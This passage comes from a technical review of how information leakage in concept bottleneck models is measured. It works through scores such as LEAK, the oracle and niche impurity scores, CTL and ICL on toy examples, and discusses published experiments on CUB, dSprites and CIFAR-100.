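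CUB's species-level annotations cause another problem. If no two species have the same annotations, the complete set of true concepts identifies the species without error, and no model can do better. LF-CBM's score of 0.01 on CUB may therefore reflect the baseline more than the model, whose concept AUC was only 0.25, compared with 0.91 for the ordinary model.

The individual gaps are more informative than their average. On CelebA, LaBo and the ordinary model have almost the same LEAK, but LaBo's surplus is spread thinly over all the concepts, while the ordinary model's comes mainly from a few, notably "big lips" and "bald". All five models also had a positive gap when the classifiers used all the concepts. Moving information from one concept to another can't easily explain this gap, so it suggests that the representations contain information from outside the concept set. But a linear classifier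 might also produce such a gap if it can use a rearranged version of the true concepts better than the concepts themselves.

### LEAK on COPY and SPLIT KEY

In COPY, where ĉ₁ also encodes c₂, both true concepts have the same correlation with the label, so either could rank first. Suppose c₁ does. The SVM on its true values does best by always predicting 1, with a precision of 0.75, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.857. The output ĉ₁ is 0.02 only when the label is 0, so a threshold of 0.03 gives an F1 score of 1 and a gap of 0.143. With both concepts, both classifiers have an F1 score of 1 and the gap is 0. Z is 1 minus the average of 0.857 and 1, or 0.0714, so LEAK is 0.143 / (2 × 0.0714) = 1, its maximum.

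If c₂ comes first instead, the first gap is 0 because ĉ₂ equals c₂, and the second gap is 0 as before, so LEAK is 0 for the same model. In a finite sample, small chance differences in correlation would determine which result occurs. Real models have more concepts, which should dampen this effect, but a leaking concept still adds to the score only from its own place in the ranking onwards. The calculation also assumes that the SVM can use very large weights, because the values it must separate are only 0.02 apart.

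In SPLIT KEY, the label is the pair (c₁, u), and the two outputs reveal the unannotated bit u only in combination. c₂ comes first because it is unrelated to the label, and neither its true value nor its output helps to predict the label. Once ĉ₁ is added, the outputs together determine u. But u is uncorrelated with each output alone, so a linear SVM gains no accuracy from the leak, and LEAK is 0 even though a full bit has leaked.

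A classifier that can compute XOR would raise the accuracy from 50% to 100% at this last step. Using accuracy instead of F1, the score would then be 0.5 / (2 × 0.625) = 0.4. Debole and colleagues acknowledge that a linear classifier may miss information that one concept encodes nonlinearly about another, so the result depends on the choice of probe.

The ranking has a similar limitation because it considers one true concept at a time. If a label is the XOR of two concepts, each has zero correlation with it, yet together they determine it completely. LEAK would treat both concepts as irrelevant. With more than two unordered classes, the correlation also depends on how one turns the classes into numbers.

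### Contributions to the decision

A classifier trained afterwards on a model's concepts can find information that the model itself ignores. In *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025) instead measure how much irrelevant concepts contribute to the model's decisions, using a score called Irrelevant Concept Contribution. They use it to compare bottleneck architectures, training strategies and decision processes, and report that models can match the best image classifiers on common datasets using only relevant concepts that contribute positively.

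Such a score excludes surplus information that does not affect the prediction, but someone must first decide which concepts are relevant. In medicine, a specialist might judge a sign irrelevant to a diagnosis. If the specialist is wrong, or if the sign is correlated with a relevant one in the data, its contribution to the prediction may be legitimate evidence.

Such a score would miss surplus information in a relevant concept, as in COPY. Both concepts there are relevant to the label, so ĉ₁ can carry a copy of c₂ without any irrelevant concept contributing to the decision. In SPLIT KEY, c₂ is irrelevant to the label, but the predictor needs ĉ₂ to recover u. The score should therefore detect SPLIT KEY, provided it can register a contribution that an output makes only in combination with another.

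### Shuffling the annotations

Another test, from *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, makes every concept irrelevant by randomly shuffling the concept annotations between training images, so nobody has to judge which concepts are relevant. Each image keeps its own label but receives the whole list of concepts from another image. This preserves the concepts' frequencies and their dependence on one another but removes their connection with the picture and its class. The test then retrains the model from scratch with the same settings and measures its accuracy on test images.

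CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, so chance accuracy is 0.010. The paper's own model and a hard concept bottleneck model both stayed at 0.010. A stochastic concept bottleneck model, which represents the dependence between concepts with a Gaussian distribution over their logits, reached 0.050. LF-CBM reached 0.653, slightly above the 0.648 it reached with the proper annotations, so its concept supervision evidently contributed almost nothing to its accuracy.

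LF-CBM computes 892 continuous concept values from a frozen image encoder, standardises them and fits a linear label predictor. When the annotations are noise, these values probably act much like the random concepts in the digit experiment: they keep enough information about the image for the predictor to recover the class. Standardising would help because it enlarges even tiny differences between images.

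The test evaluates a method of building and training models, not the particular model that someone intends to use. A high score shows that label information can pass through the concept layer even when the annotations are uninformative, and that the label predictor will use it. The same design might leak less with meaningful annotations, because the concept loss would then pull the outputs towards something the image shows.

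A score at chance also does not rule out leakage, particularly in hard models. An encoder that cannot learn its concepts does best by giving every image the same probabilities, so its bits vary little between images. When the concepts are learnable, the bits do vary, and their errors may depend on the class, which is a form of leakage the shuffled test cannot detect.

### Where accuracy on the bird photographs comes from

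Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, first measured how much the annotated concepts reveal about the species. They used the original annotations, in which one person recorded what was visible in each photograph, and left out the majority-vote version because it gives each species a unique code. The best of three types of classifier identified 37.5% of test birds correctly from these true concepts, while common concept bottleneck models exceed 70%.

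The two sets of annotations agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs, and on about 84% when the annotator was certain. A model that reported exactly what the annotator saw would therefore have a concept accuracy of about 82% on the usual benchmark. Trained models reach about 95%, which Saralajew and colleagues take as a sign that the models recognise the species and fill in its typical attributes, including ones the photograph doesn't show.

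They caution that 37% is a reference value, not a ceiling. Each photograph had only one annotator, annotators made mistakes, and yes/no labels leave out legitimate detail such as the exact shade of a wing. Part of the gap between 37% and 70% could come from the model's predictions capturing the named concepts more accurately or in more detail than the annotations do.

To find out where the rest of the accuracy came from, they trained linear probes to predict the species from the models' concept scores and compared the probes' predictions with the models' own. All figures are percentages of birds correctly identified.

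| Model and annotations used in training | Own prediction | Probe on soft scores | Probe on hard scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck model, by species | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| Joint bottleneck model, by image | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 |
| Concept embedding model, by species | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 |
| Concept embedding model, by image | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 |

For the concept embedding model, the probe received only the probability of each concept, while the label predictor received the full vectors. With per-image annotations, the label predictor was 15.3 points more accurate than the probe, which indicates that the vectors carry class information that a user reading the probabilities would not see. A probe on the vectors recovered this information with 68.6% accuracy. In the ordinary model, nearly all the class information was in the scores. With annotations by species, even the hard scores,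 which are rounded to bits, retained almost all of it.

Saralajew and colleagues then varied the design to see how class information enters the scores. They trained encoders only on the concepts, with separate features for each concept, and restricted how much of the image each feature could cover. Probe accuracy was 72% for a standard network whose features cover the whole bird, 43% when every feature was limited to a patch of 33 × 33 pixels, 32% with patches of 17 pixels, and 16% with patches of 9 pixels. Adding joint training to the 33-pixel version raised probe accuracy to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%.

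They conclude that most of the class information comes from visual context outside the local patch, and note that 43% is close to the 37% that the true concepts support. The match is suggestive, but smaller patches also make the concepts harder to recognise. Concept accuracy fell from 96% with the standard network to 90% with 33-pixel patches and 76% with 9-pixel patches. When they trained the 33-pixel version on per-image annotations, the probe reached only 25%, well below the 37% reference value. Some of the drop must therefore come from losing concept information rather than from removing leakage.

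Even with restricted patches, the encoder often used the bird's head to predict attributes of the body, wings and tail, because the head is a good clue to the species. With annotations by species, the strongest response for head concepts lay near the head in 80% of cases, but the strongest response for body concepts lay near the annotated body part in only 18%. Per-image annotations reduced this bias, changing the figures to 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

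Whether this amounts to leakage depends on which annotations count as the true concepts. The majority-vote annotations determine the species completely, so if they are the true concepts, conditional leakage is 0 for any encoder. If the per-image annotations are used instead, the concepts are incomplete, and the same outputs can leak a lot. Saralajew and colleagues agree with Espinosa Zarlenga that some leakage may be benign when concepts are incomplete, and recommend finding the source of the extra accuracy before crediting it to the concepts.

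## The oracle impurity score and the niche impurity score

The tests in the previous section all predict the label, whereas Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measure how well the output for one concept predicts the other concepts. They built on an informal check by Mahinpei and colleagues, who found that two outputs each predicted a missing third concept with an AUC of about 0.75, where clean outputs would have scored about 0.5. The 0.5 baseline holds only for independent concepts, and real concepts usually depend on one another, so Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues replaced it with the AUC that the true concepts achieve when they predict one another.

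The oracle impurity score (OIS) measures impurity in each output separately, and the niche impurity score (NIS) measures it in groups of outputs.

### How the oracle impurity score works

For a model with k concepts, OIS takes four steps.

1. For every pair of an output i and a concept j, train a small neural network to predict the true concept j from output i alone, and record its AUC on held-out examples. The resulting k × k table is the purity matrix.
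2. Build the same table with the true concepts in place of the outputs. This is the oracle matrix, and it records how well each true concept predicts every other.
3. Subtract the oracle matrix from the purity matrix, entry by entry.
4. Take the Frobenius norm of the difference, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and multiply it by 2/k.

In symbols, with π for a table of AUCs,

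OIS = (2/k) · ‖π(ĉ, c) − π(c, c)‖_F.

A useful AUC lies between 0.5 and 1, so corresponding entries in the two tables differ by at most 0.5, and the factor 2/k keeps the score between 0 and 1. Each table has k² entries, so the Frobenius norm of their difference is k times the root-mean-square difference, and OIS is twice that root-mean-square difference. An OIS of 0.2 means that the AUCs typically differ from the oracle's by 0.1.

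The probes in the paper have one hidden layer of 32 units. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues train them on 80% of the model's test data and compute the AUCs on the remaining 20%. They regard the AUC as a stand-in for mutual information, and prefer it because it is bounded, easy to compute and works for vectors as well as single numbers. However, the number of probes grows with the square of the number of concepts, so the 112 attributes in the CUB bird dataset require 12,544 probes.

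In the COPY example, the two concepts are independent, ĉ₂ equals c₂, and ĉ₁ encodes both concepts. An ideal probe gives the following AUCs, with the oracle's in parentheses.

| | Predicting c₁ | Predicting c₂ |
|---|---|---|
| From ĉ₁ | 1 (1) | 1 (0.5) |
| From ĉ₂ | 0.5 (0.5) | 1 (1) |

Only one entry differs, by 0.5. The Frobenius norm is 0.5, and multiplying by 2/2 leaves an OIS of 0.5.

### Missing information raises the score too

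OIS squares the differences, so it rises whether an output predicts a concept worse or better than the oracle does. In BLUR, half the images are too blurry to show either concept, and both outputs are 0.5 on those images. The outputs correctly rank an image with a concept above one without it unless both images are blurry. A quarter of such pairs are blurry, and each counts as half correct, so the AUC is 0.875 instead of 1. Each diagonal entry is therefore 0.125 too low, while the off-diagonal entries match the oracle's. This makes OIS √(2 × 0.125²), or about 0.18, even though nothing has leaked.

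Ordinary concept error raises OIS because the score includes the diagonal, which records how well each output predicts its own concept and is always 1 for the oracle. A model that outputs two hard bits, each wrong at random 11% of the time and otherwise clean, scores 0.16. Purely random outputs score 1/√k when the k concepts are independent. For two concepts this is 0.71, which is worse than COPY.

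Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues deliberately count missing information as impurity, along with surplus information. The matrix of differences is more useful for measuring leakage before it is squared, because positive off-diagonal entries are surpluses and negative diagonal entries are concept errors.

OIS also depends on the number of concepts. If eight clean and independent concepts are added to the two in COPY, ĉ₁ still contains a perfect copy of c₂, but OIS falls from 0.5 to 0.1 because only one of 100 entries is wrong. With 112 concepts in total, it would be 0.009. The same OIS on two datasets can therefore mean very different amounts of copying in individual outputs.

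Dependence between concepts also lowers the score, although it cannot make a perfect model look impure. Suppose the two concepts in COPY agree on 80% of images. Each true concept then predicts the other with an AUC of 0.8, and a perfect model still has an OIS of 0. But an output that copies the other concept can exceed the oracle's AUC by only 0.2, so OIS is 0.2 instead of 0.5. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call their scores robust to correlated concepts because the ranking of the methods they tested stayed the same with and without correlation. That supports comparing models on one dataset, but it does not show whether a given value means the same on another.

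### How the niche impurity score works

OIS probes one output at a time, so it cannot detect information that appears only when several outputs are combined. Testing every subset of outputs would be impractical. NIS instead uses correlation to decide which outputs belong with a concept, and then tests the rest. The term "niche" comes from ecology, where it means a part of the environment that supports a particular kind of life.

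1. For every output i and concept j, compute the absolute Pearson correlation between them. If the output is a vector, use the component with the highest correlation.
2. Choose a threshold β between 0 and 1. The niche of concept j is the set of outputs whose correlation with it exceeds β.
3. Predict concept j from the outputs outside its niche, called the niche's complement, and record the AUC. This is the niche impurity of concept j at β.
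4. Average over the concepts, then integrate over β from 0 to 1. The paper approximates the integral with 21 evenly spaced thresholds.

In symbols, with NIⱼ(β) for the AUC of step 3,

NIS = ∫₀¹ (1/k) Σⱼ NIⱼ(β) dβ.

At a low threshold β, almost any correlation puts an output into a concept's niche, so few outputs remain outside it. As β rises, more outputs leave the niche. A score near 0.5 means that the outputs outside the niches predict the concepts no better than chance, while a score near 1 means that they predict every concept almost perfectly.

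In COPY, ĉ₁ has a correlation of 0.9998 with c₁ but only 0.02 with c₂, because the copy of c₂ changes ĉ₁ by only 0.02. When the target is c₁, the complement contains only ĉ₂ for nearly every β, and the AUC is 0.5. When the target is c₂, ĉ₁ moves from the niche to the complement once β exceeds 0.02, and a classifier trained on the complement then recovers c₂ with an AUC of 1. The two targets contribute 0.50 and 0.99, so NIS is about 0.745. With the paper's 21 thresholds, it is 0.75.

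NIS would have been lower if ĉ₁ had been more strongly correlated with c₂. For example, if ĉ₁ is the plain average of c₁ and c₂, its correlation with each is 0.71. It then belongs to the niche of c₂ for all thresholds up to 0.71, so step 3 excludes it from the test, and NIS is only 0.63. NIS is therefore better at detecting small nonlinear codes, which hardly affect the correlation, than large linear mixtures.

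A variant of SPLIT KEY shows why it helps to test groups of outputs. In the original, the unannotated bit u can be recovered only by combining the outputs. In the variant, u is annotated as a third concept, and the model predicts it correctly with a separate output. OIS is 0, since no single output predicts a concept that it shouldn't. But ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ lie outside the niche of u, and a classifier trained on both recovers u perfectly. The three concepts contribute 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so NIS is 0.67.

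In the original SPLIT KEY, the niche impurity score (NIS) stays at 0.5. Both scores test only whether outputs predict annotated concepts, and u is not an annotated concept. The table gives the ideal values for the four cases, assuming that the surplus bits in SPLIT KEY and BACKGROUND change an output as little as the copy does in COPY, and that NIS trains a new classifier for every complement.

| | COPY | SPLIT KEY | BACKGROUND | BLUR |
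|---|---|---|---|---|
| OIS | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.177 |
| NIS | 0.745 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.610 |

Both scores rank BLUR, where nothing has leaked, as worse than SPLIT KEY, where a full bit of information about the label has leaked. They also measure less than some users might expect. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi et al., 2026) describes leakage as extraneous information about the input and cites OIS and NIS as the scores proposed to quantify it. Neither score responds to the background colour in BACKGROUND, which is extraneous information of this kind.

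### The niche score has no oracle

OIS subtracts how well the true concepts predict one another. Because NIS lacks this correction, real dependence between concepts can raise it above 0.5 even in a perfect model.

If two concepts agree on 80% of images and each is present in half of all images, their correlation is 0.6. For a model whose outputs are exactly the true bits, both outputs are in the niche at thresholds below 0.6, so the complement is empty and the AUC is 0.5. At thresholds above 0.6, the complement contains the other concept's output, which predicts the target with an AUC of 0.8. The NIS is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62, slightly more than BLUR's score, while the OIS is 0.

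For any correlation ρ between two such concepts, the perfect model's NIS is (1 + ρ − ρ²)/2. It rises from 0.5 at ρ = 0 to 0.625 at ρ = 0.5, then falls back to 0.5 at ρ = 1 because strongly correlated outputs stay in each other's niches over a wider range of thresholds. A correction for dependence therefore can't assume that more dependence always means a higher score. A simple remedy would be to compute NIS on the true concepts as well and report the difference.

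That would not fix another problem, which explains BLUR's score. Each BLUR output has a correlation of only 0.71 with its own concept, so at thresholds above 0.71 it is excluded from that concept's niche and joins the complement, where it predicts the concept with an AUC of 0.875. NIS counts this as impurity, although the output is supposed to predict that concept.

An output that predicts its concept perfectly can still fall outside that concept's niche, depending on the output's scale. Suppose that a logit is 2 or 10 when the concept is present and −2 or −10 when it is absent, equally often, and that this variation in size is unrelated to any other concept. The logit's correlation with the concept is 0.83, but passing it through a sigmoid gives a probability whose correlation is 0.99. With independent concepts, NIS is 0.58 for the logits and 0.50 for the probabilities. Both versions contain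 the same information, since each can be computed from the other, and an ideal probe would give both an OIS of 0.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained concept bottleneck models with soft outputs and with logits. The logit models generally had higher impurity on both scores, which they attribute to the wider range of values that logits can take. The OIS result is evidence for that explanation, but some of the difference in NIS may come from the scale of the logits alone.

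### Retraining or masking

The NIS values above assume a classifier trained from scratch on only the outputs in the complement. The published definition instead takes a single classifier that maps all the outputs to all the concepts, and applies it with some of its inputs masked. (Read literally, the definition masks the complement, but the surrounding explanation makes sense only if it masks the niche.) An appendix likewise describes training one helper classifier, whereas OIS uses k² probes.

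Like the definition, public code points to masking rather than retraining. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues say that they used *concept based xai* (Kazhdan, 2022), an open-source library of concept-based models and metrics, for some of their evaluation metrics. The library's niche impurity function takes a trained classifier, sets the outputs in the niche to zero, and collects the classifier's predictions without retraining it. The team wrote other metrics from scratch, so this function may not have produced the published scores.

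The choice changes what NIS measures. In COPY, a classifier trained on both outputs can predict c₂ from ĉ₂ alone, where the values 0 and 1 are far apart, so training puts little pressure on it to use differences of 0.02 in ĉ₁. Once the mask sets ĉ₂ to zero, a classifier that does not use ĉ₁ gives every image the same prediction for c₂. The AUC and NIS are then both 0.5, even though ĉ₁ still contains a perfect copy of c₂.

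Small random differences in training can also change the result, because an AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. If the masked classifier's prediction for c₂ rises slightly with ĉ₁, the AUC is 0.75 and NIS is 0.62, but if it falls slightly, they are 0.25 and 0.38. The variant of SPLIT KEY has the same weakness. A classifier with direct access to the output for u doesn't need to learn to combine the other two outputs, so masking would probably hide the distributed code that NIS should detect.

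Masking outputs with zero also gives the classifier false evidence, which differs between the two kinds of model. A soft output of zero means the concept is certainly absent, while a logit of zero means it has a probability of one half. This difference makes the models harder to compare.

Before computing the AUCs, Kazhdan's function also applies a softmax across concepts, which rescales each image's predictions so that they add up to 1. A confident prediction for one concept therefore lowers the values for the others, as if only one concept could be present. With two independent concepts, an empty niche and perfect predictions of 0 and 1, the function returns an AUC of 0.875 instead of the correct value of 1.

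A masked NIS near 0.5 is therefore weak evidence of purity. It shows that one classifier, trained on all the outputs, does poorly without those in the niche. Testing whether the remaining outputs contain the information requires retraining the classifier on each niche's complement. For CUB, that means up to 112 × 21 = 2,352 classifiers, still far fewer than OIS requires.

### Planting impurities on purpose

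Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested both scores on outputs they constructed without a neural network, so they knew where the impurity was. They generated 3,000 samples with five binary concepts. Each concept indicated whether a hidden, normally distributed variable was positive, and every pair of hidden variables had a correlation of 0.25.

For the pure version, they drew each output at random between 0.95 and 1 if the concept was present and between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent, so the exact value within the band carried no information. For the impure version, they divided each band into 16 equal slots, one for each combination of the other four concepts, and drew the output from the matching slot. For example, if the concepts are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, the last four digits form the binary number 6, so the first output lies between 0.96875 and 0.97188. Every output then reveals all five concepts,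 while rounding at 0.5 still gives a concept accuracy of 100%.

They compared OIS and NIS with four established measures of disentanglement. The table gives all the scores in percent. Lower is better for OIS and NIS, and higher is better for the others.

| Score | Pure outputs | Impure outputs |
|---|---|---|
| OIS | 4.7 | 22.6 |
| NIS | 66.3 | 72.4 |
| SAP | 48.7 | 48.8 |
| Mutual information gap | 99.9 | 99.9 |
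| R⁴ | 99.95 | 99.95 |
| DCI disentanglement | 99.99 | 99.50 |

OIS separates the two versions clearly, and NIS separates them by a smaller but statistically significant margin. Among the other metrics, only DCI disentanglement changed significantly, by half a percentage point. It measures whether each output is important for predicting just one concept.

The OIS and NIS values need more caution than the ranking. The impure outputs are about as contaminated as outputs can be, and an ideal probe would have given them an OIS of about 75%, so the trained probes found only part of the code. The pure outputs should have had an OIS of 0, but OIS squares every difference, so random errors add up instead of cancelling. If 600 of the 3,000 samples were used for testing, as in the usual 80–20 split, chance would typically move the AUC of a useless probe by about 0.024, and errors of that size off the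 diagonal could produce an OIS of 4%. NIS gave the pure outputs 66.3% instead of 50%, at least partly because the true concepts were correlated and NIS has no oracle.

The result for the mutual information gap reflects its estimator more than the idea behind the measure. For each concept, the measure finds the two outputs that share the most information with it and takes the difference between those two amounts. In the impure version every output reveals every concept, so the true gap is 0 and the score should have dropped sharply. But the experiment estimated mutual information with a histogram of 20 bins, each 0.05 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the same width as the bands that contain the code. All 16 slots of a band fall into essentially one bin, so the histogram erases the impurity before the calculation begins. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also suspected the estimator's settings,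 and took the result as support for using a trained probe.

SAP also compares the two best outputs for each concept, but it scores them by how well they predict the concept, commonly with a linear model. A linear model has only one cut-off per output, which is enough to separate the two bands but not to decode slots inside them. R⁴ uses nonlinear models but also measures how well the concept predicts the output. That probably explains why it is insensitive here, since the code moves each output by less than 0.05 and so accounts for almost none of the output's variation.

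These measures would be unsuitable for concept bottleneck models even with a better estimator. They were designed to find independent factors of variation, so they would penalize even a perfect model of correlated attributes. They also usually require a single number for each concept, which excludes designs that use vectors. Of the two new scores, only OIS avoids the first problem, because it uses an oracle for comparison.

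### What raises impurity in trained models

In one experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added a misleading clue to the dSprites training images by giving 75% of them a background whose brightness depended on the class. They trained one model on the altered training set and an identical model on the original images.

The model trained with coloured backgrounds had higher label accuracy during validation. On test images without them, both models predicted the concepts with similarly high accuracy, but the first struggled to predict the label. Correct concepts are enough to determine the label in this dataset, so its label predictor must have relied on something else in the outputs. The problem showed up in its OIS and NIS, which were both higher than the other model's, but not in its concept accuracy.

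Neither score responds to the background colour in BACKGROUND, but the scores respond to the brightness here because it reveals the class, and the class reveals the shape concept and two of the other four. An output that encodes the brightness can therefore be used to predict concepts other than its own, which is what the scores measure. They would not have responded to a background that was unrelated to every concept, or to one that signalled a property nobody had annotated.

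Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also varied network size, using the TabularToy data with independent concepts. They shrank either the concept encoder or the label predictor and kept the other's hidden layers at 128 and 64 units. Smaller networks had higher OIS and lower concept accuracy, and shrinking the encoder had the larger effect. They suggest that a model with too little capacity may be forced to encode other information in its concept outputs.

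The experiment doesn't establish that the small encoder's outputs gained information about other concepts. Lower concept accuracy raises OIS through the diagonal of the matrix even if nothing leaks, and a small encoder will make more mistakes. Separate averages for the diagonal and the rest of the matrix would show whether the outputs gained information about other concepts or only lost information about their own. The background experiment is more convincing on this point because its two models predicted the concepts about equally well.

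The broadest comparison covered methods with different amounts of supervision, each trained with five random seeds. It included soft concept bottleneck models and concept whitening, which uses concept annotations to align the axes of a network's internal representation with the concepts. CCD and SENN discover concepts using only the labels. The other four methods were autoencoders from disentanglement research. Two learn to reconstruct images without annotations, and the other two also learn from pairs of images known to share at least one factor.

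Methods without concept annotations don't specify which output represents which concept. For these, the procedure matches the output and concept with the highest AUC, then repeats with those that remain. This makes it possible to compute an OIS, but a method that spreads each concept over several outputs will have low values on the diagonal and score badly even if its outputs together contain all the information.

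The ordinary concept bottleneck model had the lowest impurity on both scores, as expected. Concept whitening had an OIS at least as high as those of the unsupervised methods, even though it learns from concept annotations and is designed to decorrelate its outputs. CCD and SENN were less pure than some of the autoencoders, although they had access to labels. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues conclude that more supervision does not guarantee purer concepts. This holds for purity as they define it, but the published scores do not separate surplus information from missing information, so they cannot show that whitening leaks more.

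The two scores ranked the autoencoders differently. Those trained on pairs of images had a higher OIS than the unsupervised ones but a lower NIS. The paper attributes the lower NIS to a loss of information, because a classifier predicted the concepts less well even when given all the outputs. NIS has no diagonal to penalise such a loss, and completely random outputs would achieve its ideal value of 0.5. A low NIS is therefore a good sign only if the model also predicts its concepts well.

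## Mutual-information scores for leaked information

Two sets of metrics from 2025 estimate mutual information directly and include information about the label, unlike the oracle and niche impurity scores. Parisini and colleagues score the concept outputs individually and in pairs, while Makonnen and colleagues score all of them together. The two approaches can give opposite results on the same model.

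### Concepts-task leakage and interconcept leakage

Parisini and colleagues define the concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for concept i as

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

This is the excess label information in one output, as a share of the label's total uncertainty. A model's CTL is the average of this value over its concepts, and users can weight the average if some concepts matter more than others. CTL sets negative differences to 0 before averaging, so a poorly learned concept cannot offset a leaking one.

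The interconcept leakage score (ICL) for concepts i and j is

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

Each fraction is 0 when the two variables are independent and 1 when each determines the other. Averaging over all other concepts j gives ICLᵢ, and averaging the ICLᵢ values gives the model's ICL. With discrete outputs, both scores lie between 0 and 1. For continuous outputs, the team estimates the quantities from the distances between neighbouring data points.

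In COPY, ĉ₁ encodes both concepts, so it contains all 0.81 bits of information about the label, while c₁ contains 0.31 bits. CTL₁ is therefore (0.81 − 0.31) / 0.81 = 0.62. CTL₂ is 0 because ĉ₂ equals c₂, so the average CTL is 0.31. For ICL, ĉ₁ has four equally likely values and an entropy of 2 bits, ĉ₂ has an entropy of 1 bit, and their mutual information is 1 bit. The true concepts have no mutual information, so ICL is 1/√2, or 0.71.

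In BLUR, where both outputs are 0.5 on blurry images, each output is less informative about the label than its true concept is, so CTL is 0. But the outputs share 1 bit of their 1.5 bits of entropy, so ICL is 1/1.5 = 0.67, almost as high as in COPY.

In SPLIT KEY, both scores are 0 because the unannotated bit u can be recovered only by combining the two outputs.

| | COPY | SPLIT KEY | BACKGROUND | BLUR |
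|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTL for concept 1 | 0.62 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average CTL | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ICL | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

Averages can hide a severe leak in one output. Adding eight clean, independent concepts to COPY, without changing the label, lowers CTL from 0.31 to 0.06 and ICL from 0.71 to 0.02, but CTL₁ remains 0.62. Parisini and colleagues therefore recommend using the per-concept values to judge which concepts are risky to correct. In two dSprites models with very different total leakage, they found that the fourth concept leaked about equally in both and the difference came from other concepts.

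### What dividing by entropy changes

The same number of leaked bits gives a lower CTL when the label has many classes. With 200 equally common bird species, the label's entropy is 7.64 bits, so one surplus bit in a concept's output adds only 0.13 to its CTL, compared with 1 for a balanced yes/no label.

Hard outputs cannot score much above 0 on CUB, the bird dataset. In its majority-vote version, the species determines every concept, so I(cᵢ; y) equals the concept's entropy. A hard output cannot share more information with the label than its own entropy, so its CTL can exceed 0 only if its values are more evenly split between 0 and 1 than the concept's. For example, a concept present in 10% of birds has an entropy of 0.47 bits. If the model predicts it in 15%, the output has an entropy of 0.61 bits, and CTLᵢ can be at most 0.14/7.64, or 0.02.

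Parisini and colleagues found that neither score differed significantly from 0 for hard models on any dataset, whether the concepts were weakly or strongly dependent. They treat this as a basic requirement for a leakage measure. On CUB, however, the CTL result follows almost entirely from the arithmetic.

ICL can be 0 even when the outputs share more information than the concepts do, because it divides shared information by entropy. Suppose two concepts agree on 80% of images and each is present in half. They share 0.28 bits and each has an entropy of 1 bit, so their fraction is 0.28. Now suppose each output also carries one extra bit, and these extra bits are unrelated to the concepts but also agree 80% of the time. The outputs then share 0.56 bits, twice as much as the concepts, but each output's entropy is also twice as high, at 2 bits. The fraction is still 0.28, so ICL is 0.

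*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand et al., 2026) uses a version of ICL that avoids this problem. It subtracts the two amounts of shared information before dividing by √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)), which gives 0.28/2 = 0.14 in the example above. Both versions are called ICL, and they agree whenever the true concepts are independent, as in COPY, but they can differ when the concepts are correlated.

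### When one model leaks more than another

Parisini and colleagues propose a leakage criterion for comparing two models, or two classes of models trained several times. Model A leaks more than model B if both scores are higher for A with high statistical confidence, or if one score is and the other is statistically compatible between the two. If one score is higher for A and the other is higher for B, the criterion is inconclusive.

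The second condition can rank models incorrectly. BLUR and SPLIT KEY both have a CTL of 0, but ICL is 0.67 for BLUR and 0 for SPLIT KEY. The criterion therefore ranks BLUR as leakier, although nothing has leaked in BLUR and a full bit has leaked in SPLIT KEY. Parisini and colleagues call their criterion sufficient for higher leakage, but that holds only if shared uncertainty counts as leakage.

This matters because the comparison sometimes depends on ICL alone. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applied the scores and the criterion to models that diagnose acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure. CTL did not differ materially between the models, so only ICL could distinguish them. If some patients' records were less informative than others about several concepts at once, the outputs would share that uncertainty and ICL would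 rise for the same reason as in BLUR.

The scores are easier to interpret when both change in the same direction. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) trained a group of models to differ in their concept predictions, which might have caused those predictions to carry extra information. On AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs, the group's mean CTL was 0.157, compared with 0.184 for the baseline, and its mean ICL was also slightly lower. The pattern held across individual models, so training them to differ did not appear to increase leakage.

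### Stronger concept supervision and the remaining floor

Parisini and colleagues tested how concept supervision affects leakage by training soft and logit models with low, intermediate and high values of λ, the weight of the concept loss. Leakage fell as λ rose. Soft and logit models leaked about equally at low λ, but raising λ reduced leakage less in the logit models.

The leakage scores never reached zero. They levelled off at a minimum that depended on the dataset and the type of model, and that was higher for logits than for probabilities on every dataset. Above a λ of about 10, training often failed in other ways. On TabularToy with a correlation of 0.25, label accuracy exceeded 90% in only three of five training runs at each of λ = 10, 20 and 50. In soft models trained on 3dshapes, leakage rose again to well above its minimum. The team suggests using CTL and ICL to find a range of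 λ high enough to limit leakage but low enough to avoid these failures.

The floor may partly have the same cause as the leak in the digit experiments, where concept probabilities also reflected how far an image was from the boundary between "present" and "absent". The hidden variables in TabularToy are correlated, so an output that reflects its variable's size as well as its sign carries more information about the other concepts and the label than the concept itself does. Giving the concept loss more weight does not directly penalise this extra information.

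Some of the floor may not be leakage. ICL rises when outputs are uncertain about the same difficult inputs, as in BLUR. Clipping also biases the score slightly upward, because it keeps positive random estimation errors and discards negative ones. For a concept with no true surplus and normally distributed errors, the expected score is about 0.4 times the standard deviation of the error.

### Missing concepts

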